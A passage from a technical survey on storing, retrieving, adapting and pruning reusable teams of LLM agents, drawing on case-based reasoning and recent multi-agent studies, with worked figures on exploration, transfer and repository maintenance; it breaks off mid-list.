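The stored team's advantage might also be the same in every row. If so, the similarity score doesn't predict which team will work, and no threshold will help. The builder needs a different measure, such as the list of missing roles or a description of how the work divides. Even with a useful measure, a threshold applies only to the encoder used to set it, because different encoders give different cosines for the same two texts.

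An evaluator should include some requests that no stored team suits. For example, if the repository holds only teams that handled migrations, a request could be to find out why a server stops every night. The results should show how often the system returned a team for these requests and how often it returned nothing when a good team was available, because an overall success rate can hide both mistakes.

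### How a system gets stuck with a worse team

Several teams will often pass the threshold, and the system may have tried only one of them on this kind of task. If it keeps reusing the first team that worked, it may never try a better one.

Suppose two teams can fix billing bugs. Team A succeeds 60 percent of the time and team B 70 percent. The system picks one at random for each task until a run succeeds, then stores that team and reuses it for good. On any early task, the chance of picking A and succeeding is $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$, and the chance of picking B and succeeding is $0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.35$. The probability that the first success belongs to A is therefore

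$$\frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.35} = 0.46$$

The system settles on the worse team 46 percent of the time. Its average success rate after that is $0.46 \times 60 + 0.54 \times 70 = 65.4$ percent. Choosing a team at random for every task would give 65 percent, so the repository barely improves on chance. Always using team B would give 70 percent.

The model assumes that the tasks are all of one kind, that the two success rates never change, that the judge is always right, and that later failures don't count against the stored team. The last assumption is realistic for any repository that records only successes. Team A will fail on 40 percent of its later tasks, and the repository will have no record of those failures. Real systems are usually less rigid, since different requests retrieve different cases and a model may alter the team. The first success is also a more reliable guide when one team is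 far better than the other. With success rates of 10 and 90 percent, the system would settle on the worse team only 10 percent of the time.

The remedy is to keep trying alternatives occasionally. A standard way to decide when is the upper-confidence rule, which gives each team $i$ the score

$$U_i = \hat{p}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{n_i}}$$

and picks the team with the highest. Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the team's success rate so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the system has used it, and $N$ is the total number of runs by all the teams. The square root is an exploration bonus, which is large for a team with few runs and shrinks as the system uses it more. Every team needs one run before the formula applies.

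Suppose team A has succeeded in 10 of 16 runs and team B in 2 of 4. Team A has the higher success rate, 0.625 against 0.5, but its bonus is 0.61 and team B's is 1.22. Adding each team's success rate and bonus gives scores of 1.24 for team A and 1.72 for team B, so the system tries team B again. Four runs are too few to reject a team. If team B keeps failing, its success rate and bonus both fall, and the system goes back to team A.

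The rule prevents permanent lock-in, but it learns slowly when two teams are close. A rough calculation that ignores luck gives these results for the 60 and 70 percent teams:

| Tasks so far | Tasks given to the worse team | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39 | 66.1% |
| 1,000 | 250 | 67.5% |
| 10,000 | 880 | 69.1% |

A smaller bonus would speed this up but raise the risk of dropping the better team after a few unlucky runs. Evidence is scarce under any rule, since even after 50 runs each, the better team would have the better record only about 85 percent of the time. An unreliable judge makes the comparison harder. If it passes 90 percent of successes and 30 percent of failures, the two teams appear to succeed 66 and 72 percent of the time, and telling them apart takes about two and a half times as many runs.

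Memento shows how easily exploration can drop out of a design. In the theory behind it, the system samples cases at random, with better cases more likely. If $Q_i$ is the estimated value of case $i$, the chance of choosing that case is

$$\frac{e^{Q_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{Q_j/\alpha}}$$

where a larger $\alpha$ makes the choice more random. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and two cases valued at 0.6 and 0.7, the system would choose the lower-valued one 27 percent of the time. In the working system, Zhou and colleagues always take the cases with the highest values instead, to make the choice less random and easier to interpret. Retrieving several cases at once gives some of the alternatives a chance, and the network can generalise from one case to similar ones. But a case that starts with a low estimate may never get the runs that would correct it.

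Retrieving several cases helps less when they are nearly identical. López de Mántaras and colleagues report that the cases most similar to a query are often very similar to each other, and that product-recommendation systems made their results much more varied by accepting slightly less similar cases. A system with thirty migration teams that returns the nearest two will probably give its model two nearly identical teams. It could instead return the nearest team and the best match among those that divide the work differently.

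A company with a hundred stored teams can't realistically try them all on every kind of task. It can limit the trials to teams that pass the threshold and include "build a fresh team" as one of the options, to keep testing whether reuse is worthwhile at all. It should also confine the trials to work it can check and undo. For the rounding bug, an untested team could work on a copy of the billing service while an engineer compares the copy's invoices with correct ones. The system then has to record every result, including failures, because omitting them makes $\hat{p}_i$ and $n_i$ wrong.

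## Changing the old team to fit the new task

The shipping-label team suits the rounding bug better than the diagnosis team does, but it can't start work without changes. It has no access to the billing code, and its tester's instructions cover date formats, not invoice totals. A person or the system has to change the team, a step called adaptation in CBR. Few of the older systems could do it without help.

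### Why older systems left adaptation to people

López de Mántaras and colleagues explain that a system that sorts problems into categories can often return an old answer unchanged, because its repository probably holds many examples of each category. In design and planning, however, the repository is unlikely to contain exactly the right solution. Assembling a team is a design task, so a builder should expect most retrieved teams to need changes.

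To adapt an old solution automatically, a program needs information about what to change for each difference between the old problem and the new one. When the recipe planner CHEF replaced beef with chicken, it also had to add a step for skinning the chicken. Engineers usually had to write this information by hand, so many left adaptation to the user.

The disaster planner DIAL compromised by combining three methods of adaptation. It first looked for a stored adaptation that matched the current need, then tried a general rule such as adding or removing a step, and finally asked a person. If the person's change produced a successful plan, DIAL could store that change for later use.

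The stored cases can also supply adaptation knowledge. A method that David McSherry published in 1999 looks for two stored cases that differ in the same way as the new problem and the retrieved one, then applies the difference between their solutions to the retrieved solution. Suppose a team of three once changed a date field in the company's online shop, and a team of four changed a tax field there, with the fourth agent comparing order totals before and after. Unlike the first job, the second affects money, and the billing upgrade differs from the portal upgrade in the same way. For the billing upgrade, the method would therefore take the portal team and add an agent that compares totals.

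A language model needs no such knowledge base to edit a written procedure, though it can still miss a change that matters.

### Copying, editing and replaying

A system can copy an old solution, edit it, or replay the reasoning that produced it. The table shows how each method would adapt the portal team for the billing upgrade.

| Method | What the system does | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
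| Copying | Starts the same four agents with the same instructions | The finished team |
| Editing | Changes names and test commands, and adds or removes agents where needed | The finished team and, ideally, the old task |
| Replaying | Repeats the decisions behind the portal team, using facts about billing | The reason for each decision |

López de Mántaras and colleagues divide editing into substitution, which swaps parts of a solution, and transformation, which changes its structure. Replacing "customer portal" with "billing service" in four prompts is substitution, while adding an invoice checker to the team is transformation. A model that only substitutes can produce instructions that look tailored to the new job but leave the team's structure unchanged. An evaluator should therefore compare the old and new teams' roles and handoff graphs as well as their prompts.

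Prodigy/Analogy, an earlier planner, stored the decisions behind each plan and could replay them to replace a faulty part. For the portal team, the stored reasoning might be to list what version 5 changes, name a check that would catch a mistake in each change, and add an agent for any check the existing tests don't cover. The portal's tests covered the renamed functions, so four agents were enough. For billing, the same reasoning leads to an invoice checker, provided the first step finds the rounding change. The system should record these reasons when it designs the team, because an explanation generated by a model afterwards may be plausible but false.

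MASFly edits old procedures, but its published tests don't measure how much the editing helps. The version that uses one fixed procedure for every task lacks both retrieval and editing, so the absence of either could explain its lower scores. Testing a version that retrieves the nearest procedure and runs it unedited would isolate the effect of editing.

### How closely agents follow an example

Case-based reasoning predicts that a system that copies old teams unchanged will fail on tasks that are similar to past ones but not identical. An exact repeat needs no changes, and a similarity threshold can reject a task that is too different. A similar task passes the threshold and looks like a repeat, so the system reuses the old team without the changes the task needs.

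Xiong and colleagues tested three agents and found that the agents followed their examples more closely when the tasks were more alike. They call this experience-following. Their evidence is two running averages, one of task similarity and one of output similarity.

The agents followed bad examples too. The driving agent had a high success rate with close matches when a strict check kept most errors out of its store. When the store contained many errors, its success rate was much lower, even with close matches.

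The correlation alone doesn't prove that the agents were copying. Similar tasks usually have similar answers, so even an agent that ignored its memory would produce output closer to the stored output when the tasks were more alike. The same backbone model often wrote both outputs, so it could have made the same error twice without copying. Running averages are also a weak basis for a correlation, because if both measures drift upwards as the store grows, their averages will rise together even if the measures are unrelated from one task to the next.

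The experiment that replaced the driving agent's stored paths with correct ones is better evidence. The agent retrieved the same cases but its performance changed, so the stored outputs must have influenced the new ones. But the experiment doesn't show how much an agent would copy when the new task needs something different, and it didn't involve designing teams.

A builder can measure copying in team design by planting a detail $d$ that the new task doesn't need:

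$$\text{copying effect} = P(d \mid \text{procedure with } d) - P(d \mid \text{procedure without } d)$$

For example, the builder could add a translator to the stored portal procedure, then have the model design a billing team 50 times from the altered version and 50 times from the original. If 40 designs from the altered version include a translator and 1 from the original does, the effect is $0.80 - 0.02 = 0.78$, and the model is mostly copying. The test takes few tokens because none of the teams has to run.

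### When earlier experience gets in the way

A team can also keep habits from its earlier work. *Evolve as a Team* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta-Team, a system that revises its one shared team after each training task. Each agent reviews its own log and asks the others how its work affected theirs. The system then updates each agent's instructions, the agents' notes on one another, and the team's membership, organisation and shared rules.

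Cao and colleagues used Meta-Team to test whether experience with other tasks helps on a new kind of task. They compared three ways of preparing a team:

- **Target only:** the team learned only from training tasks of the new kind.
- **From another benchmark:** the team had already learned on a different benchmark, and its organisation didn't suit the new tasks. It then continued learning on the new kind.
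- **From the same benchmark:** the team had already learned on another category of task in the same benchmark, and its organisation did suit the new tasks. It also continued learning on the new kind.

Both teams with earlier experience did worse than the target-only team on all three measures, even though they had more training. This is more surprising for the team from the same benchmark, because its organisation was compatible with the new tasks and so can't explain the worse performance. Further practice didn't fully correct this. The team inherited rules, notes and individual instructions together, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them was responsible.

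Cao and colleagues examined two traces for possible causes. In the first, a team that had learned on GAIA's web-research questions received a programming task about anonymising personal information. The team could coordinate web searches and combine the findings into an answer, but it never set up an effective way to write and test code.

In the second trace, an inherited diagnosis rule sends the file reader's findings to the planner for a final answer. On a coding job, this rule can end the run before any agent has written code, even if every agent suits the job. The traces show how inherited behavior could do harm, but not how much of the measured loss it caused.

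Earlier experience can also help. Hao and colleagues trained Meta-Team on Python tasks and tested it on C, C++ and Java. In all three languages, it did better than a single agent and the same team without training, both at adding features and at restructuring code. This is compatible with Cao and colleagues' finding for two reasons. Hao and colleagues compared old experience with none, whereas Cao and colleagues compared it with experience of the right kind, so an old team can beat an untrained one and still lose to a team trained on a few examples of the new work. Programming in Java also needs much the same division of work as programming in Python.

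Huang and colleagues ran a harsher test with two very different benchmarks, PlanCraft (long planning problems) and WorkBench (office work). They took what each system had learned on one and applied it to the other. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved before and after the transfer.

| System | What it carried over | PlanCraft to WorkBench | WorkBench to PlanCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | A complete agent system | 66.7 → 66.7 | 76.7 → 70.0 |
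| AgentSquare | A combination of modules | 60.0 → 36.7 | 26.7 → 23.3 |
| MASS | Prompts and a topology | 46.7 → 0.0 | 70.0 → 0.0 |
| MANTA | General lessons | 43.3 → 50.0 | 70.0 → 70.0 |

The systems that carried over a finished design had lower scores in five of six comparisons. MANTA, which uses the lessons to guide the design of a new team for each task, had no drop in any comparison. Each benchmark had only 30 tasks, though, and MANTA's gain is two tasks, with several of the losses just as small. MASS's zeros may have a simple cause that even a basic edit might have fixed, such as prompts that ask for actions the new benchmark doesn't accept.

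### Which parts of a team transfer safely

A system doesn't have to reuse every part of a team. Each part depends on facts about the task or the other agents, and the more facts it depends on, the riskier it is to reuse. The table lists the parts from safest to riskiest.

| Part | What it depends on | How it could fail in the billing upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Skill: how to run a test suite | The tools work the same way | A command returns an error |
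| Role: tester | The job needs this kind of work | A role nobody needs wastes tokens, or a missing one leaves invoices unchecked |
| Handoff rule: the editor sends changes to the tester | The tester can do the next step | The work goes to an agent that can't check amounts |
| Stopping rule: finish when the tests pass | The tests cover everything that matters | The job ends with wrong invoices |

A failed skill often produces an error that another agent can see. A bad stopping rule is more dangerous because it ends the run, so no agent is left to catch the mistake. A builder should have the system write a new stopping rule from each request, even when it reuses the rest of the team.

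EvoTeam partly follows this order, since its agents keep their skills when they join a new team but not their handoff rules. Cao and colleagues argue that a skill concerns an agent's own work, while a handoff rule depends on how a particular team divides responsibility.

The ranking is an inference, because neither group transferred the parts one at a time. Hao and colleagues switched off each kind of update in turn. On a set of software repairs, the score fell by 5.4 points without updates to individual agents, 3.2 without updates to how they worked together and 2.0 without updates to the team as a whole. On research reports, the losses were 7.9, 1.4 and 3.7 points, in the same order. Updates to individual agents therefore helped most on familiar kinds of work, but they may not transfer best to new ones. Repeating the study of earlier experience while carrying over only the skills, only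 the roles or only the rules would test which transfers best.

### Keeping rules with their team

EvoTeam limits each handoff rule to the team that produced it, so lessons from one team's run can't change the rules of other teams.

In one of Cao and colleagues' cases, the task was to email individual reminders to students. Meta-Team's notes on three agents had grown to 45, 43 and 31 entries, covering topics such as numerical reasoning, code analysis and calendar work. Its team reported sending 62 emails, but they failed the benchmark's check. Meta-Team then replaced each agent's list with a single note. One new note restricted the implementer to tasks that change files or other artifacts, although the old notes had also covered using it for calendar work.

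EvoTeam succeeded at the same task. Afterwards it gave the team it had used a new rule about checking each message, and left all 198 rules of its six other teams unchanged. Meta-Team's notes disappeared only after the benchmark had scored the run, so their loss doesn't explain Meta-Team's failure, though it would affect later tasks.

EvoTeam's gains from having rules don't show whether it helps to limit each rule to the team that learned it. The limit's drawback is that each team has to separately learn useful general rules, such as "check the final version of every file". A builder could let a rule apply to all teams once several teams have learned it independently.

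### Recruiting only part of the roster

EvoTeam instructs its orchestrator to recruit the smallest team from the stored roster that can do the job. In one series of four coding tasks, the system added an integrator to a team's roster after the third. For the fourth, it reused the team but left out the integrator because the job didn't need one.

A result from Hao and colleagues suggests why recruiting from a roster helps. Meta-Team added two workers while training on tasks with about 96,000 tokens of material. In later tests, the trained team beat a single agent and the untrained team at every length except the shortest, 8,000 tokens. The extra workers probably helped with long material and may have been a burden on short tasks, where a system that recruits from a roster could have left them out.

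Leaving agents out can also go wrong. On a task to restructure a program called Carnival, EvoTeam recruited an independent verifier and Meta-Team didn't. Meta-Team's agents made late edits that nobody checked, and they submitted code with an invalid component. Meta-Team scored 44.47 out of 100 and EvoTeam 62.54. EvoTeam's handoff rules also required a check of the revised files, so the verifier may not explain the whole difference.

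Recruitment can't supply a skill that the roster lacks. EvoTeam revises a roster only after the run, so if no candidate can compare invoices, the billing upgrade will go ahead without that check. Cao and colleagues don't compare partial recruitment with starting the whole roster, so we don't know how much partial recruitment contributes on its own. That comparison would be easy to run and should measure both success and token use.

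### Repairing the team during the run

Some problems appear only once the agents start working. MASFly's Watcher reviews the work at set intervals. The default interval, in message rounds, is half the number of agents. The Watcher checks whether the agents are following the procedure, using their tools properly and avoiding repetitive loops. If it replaces an agent, the system deletes that agent's messages and tool records so they can't mislead the rest of the team. In one travel-planning run, an agent made up flight details without searching for any. The Watcher replaced it and had the new agent look up real flights.

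Liu and colleagues found that the Watcher raised the share of firm requirements met in the harder TravelPlanner mode by 12.4 percentage points. A Watcher with no access to past failures still added 8.1 points, so about two-thirds of the gain came from supervision and one-third from the stored failures. On GAIA, the full Watcher added only two or three correct answers at each of the two easier levels.

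Liu and colleagues varied how often the Watcher stepped in, and runs met the most requirements when it did so moderately often. Very frequent intervention disrupted the agents' work, and runs took longer.

There is reason to be cautious about relying on a single Watcher. Hao and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find the agent and step responsible for failures in 220 logs. On logs longer than 128,000 tokens, one model reading everything did worse than separate models that each read one agent's part, even though the full log fitted in its context. Models that read separate parts and then exchanged findings did best at all lengths. MASFly as a whole may also help less with a stronger backbone. When Hao and colleagues ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on nine sets of difficult tasks, it averaged 56.4, compared with 56.8 for a single agent. They were testing a competitor to their own system,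 but the result still suggests that the TravelPlanner gains may not carry over.

MANTA repairs the team's structure. After the agents' first round of work, the auditor looks for problems in the log. If it finds a serious one that a new structure could fix, the planner proposes one change of at most three operations, such as adding an agent, adding a link or changing what an agent can see. Ordinary code applies the change to a copy of the team and checks that the result is valid. The agents then work for one more round. In one type of repair, MANTA put two agents in sequence after finding that they had attempted the same action while working in parallel.

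Without these repairs, MANTA's success rate across 120 tasks fell from 71.7 to 60.8 percent, a difference of 13 tasks. Repairs also increased token use by 39 percent. Huang and colleagues report that success rises further when MANTA can make up to three changes, but their method exaggerates the benefit. They kept every success and reran only the failures, so retrying without repairs would also have raised the success rate. If every task had a 60 percent chance of success on each attempt, rerunning the failures once would raise the expected success rate to 84 percent.

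The audit records give a rough idea of how well individual repairs worked. The auditor flagged 200 of 450 runs. MANTA applied 151 repairs, and 69.5 percent of the repaired runs ended with a correct answer. That left about 49 flagged runs unrepaired, of which about 20 (41 percent) were correct. This comparison favours repair, but the hardest tasks may have gone unrepaired because MANTA could not find a valid change for them.

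Neither the Watcher nor MANTA's auditor would reliably catch a missing invoice check in a billing upgrade. The Watcher checks whether agents follow the procedure, and this team would follow it. MANTA's auditor might flag a team with no tester, but this team has one, and its tests pass. A system that reuses old teams therefore needs to compare the old and new tasks before the run starts. For each difference, a model should either change the team or explain why it doesn't need to change.

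When a person or model finds a missing step, the system should store the reason with the repaired team, much as DIAL stored successful changes. For example, the reason for adding an invoice comparison to the billing team would also apply to a payroll upgrade that starts from the portal team.

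## Removing stored teams as the repository grows

After a year, the company's repository might hold several hundred teams. Dozens would be variations on the portal team, while a few would be the only teams that can do a particular kind of work. A team pattern takes up almost no disk space, but CBR researchers found that a growing store can still make a system worse, and that deleting the wrong cases can do more damage than keeping them.

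### When a case costs more than it saves

The utility problem occurs when searching for stored knowledge costs more than using it saves. Smyth and Keane, in *Remembering To Forget* (1995), discuss a formula by Steven Minton for the value of one stored item:

$$Utility = (ApplicationFreq \times AverageSavings) - MatchCost$$

Suppose the system shows its model a summary of every stored team on each task, and each summary takes 400 tokens. It uses one team on 2 percent of tasks and saves 30,000 tokens each time by not designing a new one. That team's utility is $0.02 \times 30{,}000 - 400 = 200$ tokens per task. If the system then stores a second team that does the same job and takes over half of the first team's tasks, the utility of each is $0.01 \times 30{,}000 - 400 = -100$ tokens per task. The first team works as well as before, but its summary now uses more tokens than reusing the team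 saves.

Schack (2023), in *Case-Base Maintenance Beyond Case Deletion*, notes that better indexing and parallel computing have made slow search much less of a problem in all but the largest case bases. But as its repository grows, a system built on language models uses more tokens and makes worse choices.

### What growth costs a language-model system

Most of the measurements come from libraries of skills, which are written instructions that an agent can load for one kind of work. *Graph-of-Skills* (2026) compared loading a whole library with searching it, using GPT-5.2 Codex. As the library grew from 500 to 2,000 skills, loading everything raised average token use from 1.93 to 5.84 million. With an embedding search, token use stayed between 1.10 and 1.24 million. At 200 skills, however, loading everything gave slightly better results than the paper's own search method. A builder with fewer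 than a hundred stored teams, as in MASFly, could therefore test whether a search step is worth having yet.

Choosing the right team also gets harder as the repository grows. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, measured how often models picked the right skill from libraries of 5 to 200. Accuracy stayed high up to a certain size and then dropped sharply. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports Li's figures as 92 percent at 64 skills, 78 percent at 128 and 64 percent at 256, but 256 is outside the range Li describes, so the exact curve is uncertain. Li attributes much of the drop to skills with similar descriptions, not to size alone. Early results suggest that models choose better when they pick a category first and then a skill within it.

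In smaller libraries, *Skill-Use* (2026) found a different pattern. The right skill was always present, along with up to 29 others picked at random. Most of the drop in performance came as the library grew from one skill to ten, and performance changed little after that. The agents' usual mistake was to load no skill rather than a wrong one. Skills picked at random are seldom similar to the right one, which may explain why the agents rarely confused them. In a repository of teams, a log entry of "no team reused" can therefore mean either that a suitable team was overlooked or that none was stored.

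A store that nobody supervises usually collects bad entries as it grows, so the effect of size is easy to confuse with the effect of quality. *SkillOps* (2026) tested libraries of 200 to 2,000 skills, and in its main experiment the share of degraded skills rose with size. Even so, the success rates of three methods barely changed or rose slightly, while another method lost about four points per 1,000 extra skills. The paper also includes a version that better isolates the effect of growth by keeping half the skills degraded at every size.

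Near-copies can also crowd more useful cases out of the prompt. *Decocted Experience Improves Test-Time Inference in LLM Agents* (2026) grouped similar memories and kept a smaller set. A medium-sized set beat the full store, even though memories retrieved from the full store matched the new task most closely. A very small set did noticeably worse.

The most relevant test, in *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Hao, Cai and colleagues, 2026), used teams with DiscernMem, a memory in which each stored rule belongs to one role. A model checks whether the role already has an equivalent rule before adding a new one. On planning problems, the team scored 23.8 when the system stored every new rule, and between 28.0 and 29.6 when it compared each with at least five existing rules. Giving agents more rules didn't reliably help either. The best number per role was two for planning and one for programming.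 *MemCollab* (2026) likewise reports that performance rose and then fell as the number of retrieved memories increased, with the turning point depending on the task.

Crowding is still a poor warning sign of collapse. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) found this after examining 805 snapshots of agent memories from 13 methods. A builder should remove duplicates, but shouldn't assume that a store is healthy because its entries look varied.

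### Which cases a system can afford to lose

A stored case can speed up work that other cases also make possible, or it can be the only case that makes some work possible. Minton's formula measures only the first kind of value. To measure the second, Smyth and Keane define two sets for each case $c$ in a repository $C$:

$$Coverage(c) = \{c' \in C : Adaptable(c, c')\}$$

$$Reachable(c) = \{c' \in C : Adaptable(c', c)\}$$

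$Adaptable(c, c')$ means that the system can solve the problem in $c'$ by adapting $c$. A team's coverage is therefore the set of stored tasks it can handle, and its reachability set is the set of stored teams that can handle its own task. Ideally both sets would be based on future tasks, but nobody can list those, so the stored tasks serve as a sample of them.

The two sets sort cases into four categories. The table lists them in the order in which the system should delete them.

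| Category | What defines it | What deleting it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary | Another case can solve its problem and covers everything it covers, and more | Some efficiency |
| Support | It belongs to a group of cases with the same coverage | Nothing essential, unless the whole group goes |
| Spanning | Its coverage links areas that other cases already cover | Nothing essential, unless those other cases go |
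| Pivotal | No other case can solve its problem | The ability to solve that problem |

Smyth and Keane call this policy footprint deletion. If several cases qualify, the system can delete the one that the largest number of other cases can replace, or the one with the lowest utility by Minton's formula.

Suppose the company's repository holds four teams:

| Team | Task it was built for | Stored tasks it can handle | Teams that can handle its task | Uses last quarter |
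|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upgrade billing and compare invoices | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | Fix the date format on shipping labels | 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 30 |
| 3 | Upgrade the customer portal | 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 45 |
| 4 | Find out why a server stops every night | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A policy that deletes the least-used team removes team 4, the repository's only team for diagnosing faults. Under the competence rule, teams 1 and 4 are pivotal. Teams 2 and 3 are auxiliary, because team 1 can handle everything they can. Three teams can handle task 2 and only two can handle task 3, so the system deletes team 2 first, although it is one of the busiest. The remaining teams can still handle all four tasks, but somewhat less efficiently, since a small label fix now goes to a team with an agent for reading release notes.

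Smyth and Keane tested the idea on a program that valued houses. It began with 50 cases, which could solve all 160 test problems. As it learned, it could keep no more than 75. At the end, it could still solve every problem with footprint deletion, compared with 86 percent with random deletion and 80 percent with deletion by Minton's utility. By their count, 27 well-chosen cases from the original 50 would have been enough. When they set the limit just above 25, footprint deletion reached about 90 percent and the older policies about 60. This was one small program in a simple domain, but it shows that a policy meant to keep useful cases can do worse than random deletion.

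The program could not solve a problem without a suitable case. Smyth and Keane contrast this with planners that can solve problems from scratch and store knowledge only to save time, so deletion never leaves them unable to solve a problem. Agent systems are somewhere in between, because a language model can design a new team. If server faults make up 2 percent of requests, and success on them falls from 80 percent with team 4 to 65 percent with a fresh team, deleting team 4 lowers overall success by only 0.3 percentage points. The drop would probably be larger in MASFly, which always retrieves its two nearest cases, because the model would have to design a diagnosis team from two procedures for something else.

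### Why coverage is hard to measure for teams

A builder has to run a team on another team's task to learn whether the team can handle it. A repository of 100 teams has 9,900 pairings of a team with another team's task. Running each pairing five times, at 100,000 tokens per run (roughly what MANTA used), would take about 5 billion tokens.

The results would also be noisy. Suppose the builder counts a team as capable if it succeeds in at least three of five runs. A team that truly succeeds 60 percent of the time would fail this test about a third of the time. Lucky passes are more dangerous. If only team 4 can handle server faults reliably and each of the 99 other teams would succeed 10 percent of the time, each of those teams has less than a 1 percent chance of passing, but there is a 57 percent chance that at least one will. Team 4 would then no longer count as pivotal. Before deleting a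 team, the system should therefore run its supposed replacement again on several tasks of that kind.

Maintenance can be slow even when each comparison takes little computation. In *Case-Base Maintenance*, Zhang, Zhang and Leake (2016) processed a stream of 1,000 travel-agency cases, using similarity as a stand-in for adaptation. The method that kept the closest matches took nearly ten hours with a store of at most 100 cases, though the code was not optimised. Another method decides on each case as it arrives, keeping it only if it adds enough coverage to one of several candidate stores. It took about half as long and ended with the best coverage, but Zhang and colleagues scored coverage with the function this method is designed to maximise.

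DiscernMem measures value directly. After a task $q$, it reruns the whole team with only memory $m$ and again with no memories, and compares the scores:

$$\Delta(q) = s(q; m) - s(q; \varnothing)$$

Valuing one rule on one task takes two full-team runs, one with the rule and one without memories. Valuing five rules takes six runs, because all five share the run without memories. Hao, Cai and colleagues acknowledge that this works only for tasks that the system can repeat and score automatically, which excludes jobs with irreversible actions. A rule that helps only in combination with another agent's rule can also look useless when tested alone. For a repository of teams, the equivalent test is the comparison of stored and fresh teams that sets the retrieval threshold.

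Coverage also depends on what Schack calls the representativeness assumption, that future problems will resemble the stored ones. This assumption is least reliable when a store is new or the work is changing. A repository that admits only successes is a biased sample of requests, so a builder should estimate coverage from the log of all requests, including the failed ones.

### What deletion did to three agents

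Xiong and colleagues also tested deletion by usage on their health-records, driving and network-attack agents. One rule removed records that few recent tasks had retrieved. A second, used in the earlier comparison, removed records whose past uses had gone badly. A third combined the two. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right, with the final number of records in brackets.

| Judge and deletion policy | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
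|---|---|---|---|
| Strict check, no deletion | 38.89 (1,012) | 50.94 (1,178) | 63.33 (860) |
| Strict check, rarely used records deleted | 39.04 (302) | 50.94 (467) | 61.83 (148) |
| Strict check, both rules | 42.88 (248) | 49.81 (323) | 63.50 (82) |
| Model as judge, no deletion | 31.35 (1,881) | 37.04 (1,161) | 60.67 (1,083) |
| Model as judge, rarely used records deleted | 30.30 (379) | 36.39 (426) | 59.58 (163) |
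| Model as judge, both rules | 29.52 (377) | 35.63 (372) | 53.83 (160) |

With a strict check, the combined policy cut the health-records store from 1,012 to 248 records while accuracy rose from 38.89 to 42.88 percent. Removing only the records with poor results left 784 records and reached 42.65 percent, so that rule accounts for nearly all of the accuracy gain, while deletion by usage accounts for most of the reduction in size.

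With a model as judge, deleting records by their past results lowered the network-attack agent's score by 7.6 points. The judge's errors probably caused the drop. A shortage of records can't explain it, because the store ended with 1,115 records, slightly more than without deletion.

A builder who copies the paper's formula for the combined policy would delete only records that meet both conditions, because the formula multiplies them. The system in the experiment must have deleted records that met either condition, because its stores ended smaller than under either rule alone.

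Deleting rarely used records removed between 60 and 85 percent of each store and never lowered performance by as much as two points. That seems to contradict Smyth and Keane, whose program lost a fifth of its competence when it deleted cases by utility. One reason may be that these agents can often complete a task without a close precedent. Another is that an average hides losses on rare tasks. If 1 percent of requests concern server faults and success on them falls from 80 to 40 percent, the overall rate drops by only 0.4 points. An evaluator should therefore compare results before and after deletion for each kind of task.

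### Forgetting within a single task

The strongest recent result in favour of forgetting comes from many attempts at a single task, not from a repository. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), four agents worked in parallel to improve a program and could read one another's solutions. Three times during each run, the system discarded every agent's conversation and all the earlier solutions except the best one, and all four agents restarted from that solution.

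They compared this team with a single agent and with four agents working separately. Each setup had the same budget ($20 or $40, depending on the task), used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and ran three times on each of four tasks. The team that forgot had the best average on all four tasks. It beat the separate agents by 14 percent on a programming contest, 15 percent on a grid puzzle, 10 percent on speeding up a low-level program and 2 percent on training a small language model.

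The separate agents couldn't read one another's work, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of forgetting. Tan and colleagues isolated it in a second experiment on the programming contest. They took runs that had stopped improving and gave each agent 30 more attempts, either with its history or without it.

| Starting point | Gain with history | Gain after forgetting | Cost with history | Cost after forgetting |
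|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1.6% | 4.5% | $6.66 | $3.44 |
| Four separate agents | 1.9% | 7.0% | $27.51 | $13.97 |
| Team of four | 1.4% | 9.2% | $24.67 | $15.32 |

Each row averages three runs, and the team's gain after forgetting varied widely (a standard deviation of 6.9 points). In the first ten attempts, the agents' typical edit was also larger without the history (40 lines, compared with 6 with it).

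This supports clearing an agent's history when a long task stalls. It doesn't show that a repository should delete teams, because the system kept its best result and discarded only the record of how the agents reached it. The closest equivalent for a repository is to start a new team from the stored pattern and leave the logs of earlier runs out of its prompt.

The fragments left after a deletion also matter. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026) removed parts of two coding agents' histories during their runs. When it deleted a quarter of both the reasoning and the tool output, one agent solved 31 tasks with immediate deletion and 69 with delayed deletion. Agents sometimes mistook the leftover fragments for damage to the program and tried to repair it. A team pattern with half its handoff rules missing might similarly mislead a model. Schack proposes shrinking cases by removing parts of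 them. For teams, the log is the safest part to cut from a prompt, while the roles, rules and conditions should stay together.

### Pools of agents that only grow

WorkflowOps saves the agents it creates to disk for later runs and has no rule for deleting them. At about 3.5 new agents per problem, keeping every new agent from its test of 300 problems would add about 1,050 agents to the original 35, and the matrix of handoffs would grow to nearly 1.2 million entries.

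Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether later tasks reused, refined or pruned the new agents. A builder can find out by plotting the number of agents created per task. If later tasks reuse stored agents, that number should fall as the pool fills. If it stays at 3.5, the system is storing agents that it doesn't reuse.

The share of stored rules that DiscernMem reused varied widely. On programming problems, it ended with 161 to 296 rules, depending on the team design, and supplied over 90 percent of them to an agent at least once. On one set of factual questions, it ended with 1,367 to 4,960 rules, and the largest of those stores had the lowest share supplied, at 40 percent. These percentages include every rule an agent received, whether or not it helped.

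### A maintenance routine

**What to log.** The admission checks already require a log of every attempt and the stored cases it received. For maintenance, the system should also record how many tokens each attempt used and any request for which it found no team. For each stored team, it should list the kinds of task the team has handled and the other teams that have succeeded at the same kinds. The system can then collect much of the coverage data during ordinary work.

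To decide when to start removing teams, the system can hide a random half of the repository from the search for a small share of requests. If those requests go as well as the others, the repository has become larger than it needs to be. This test is a better trigger than a round number of teams.

**What to delete first.** The routine can work through the store in this order:

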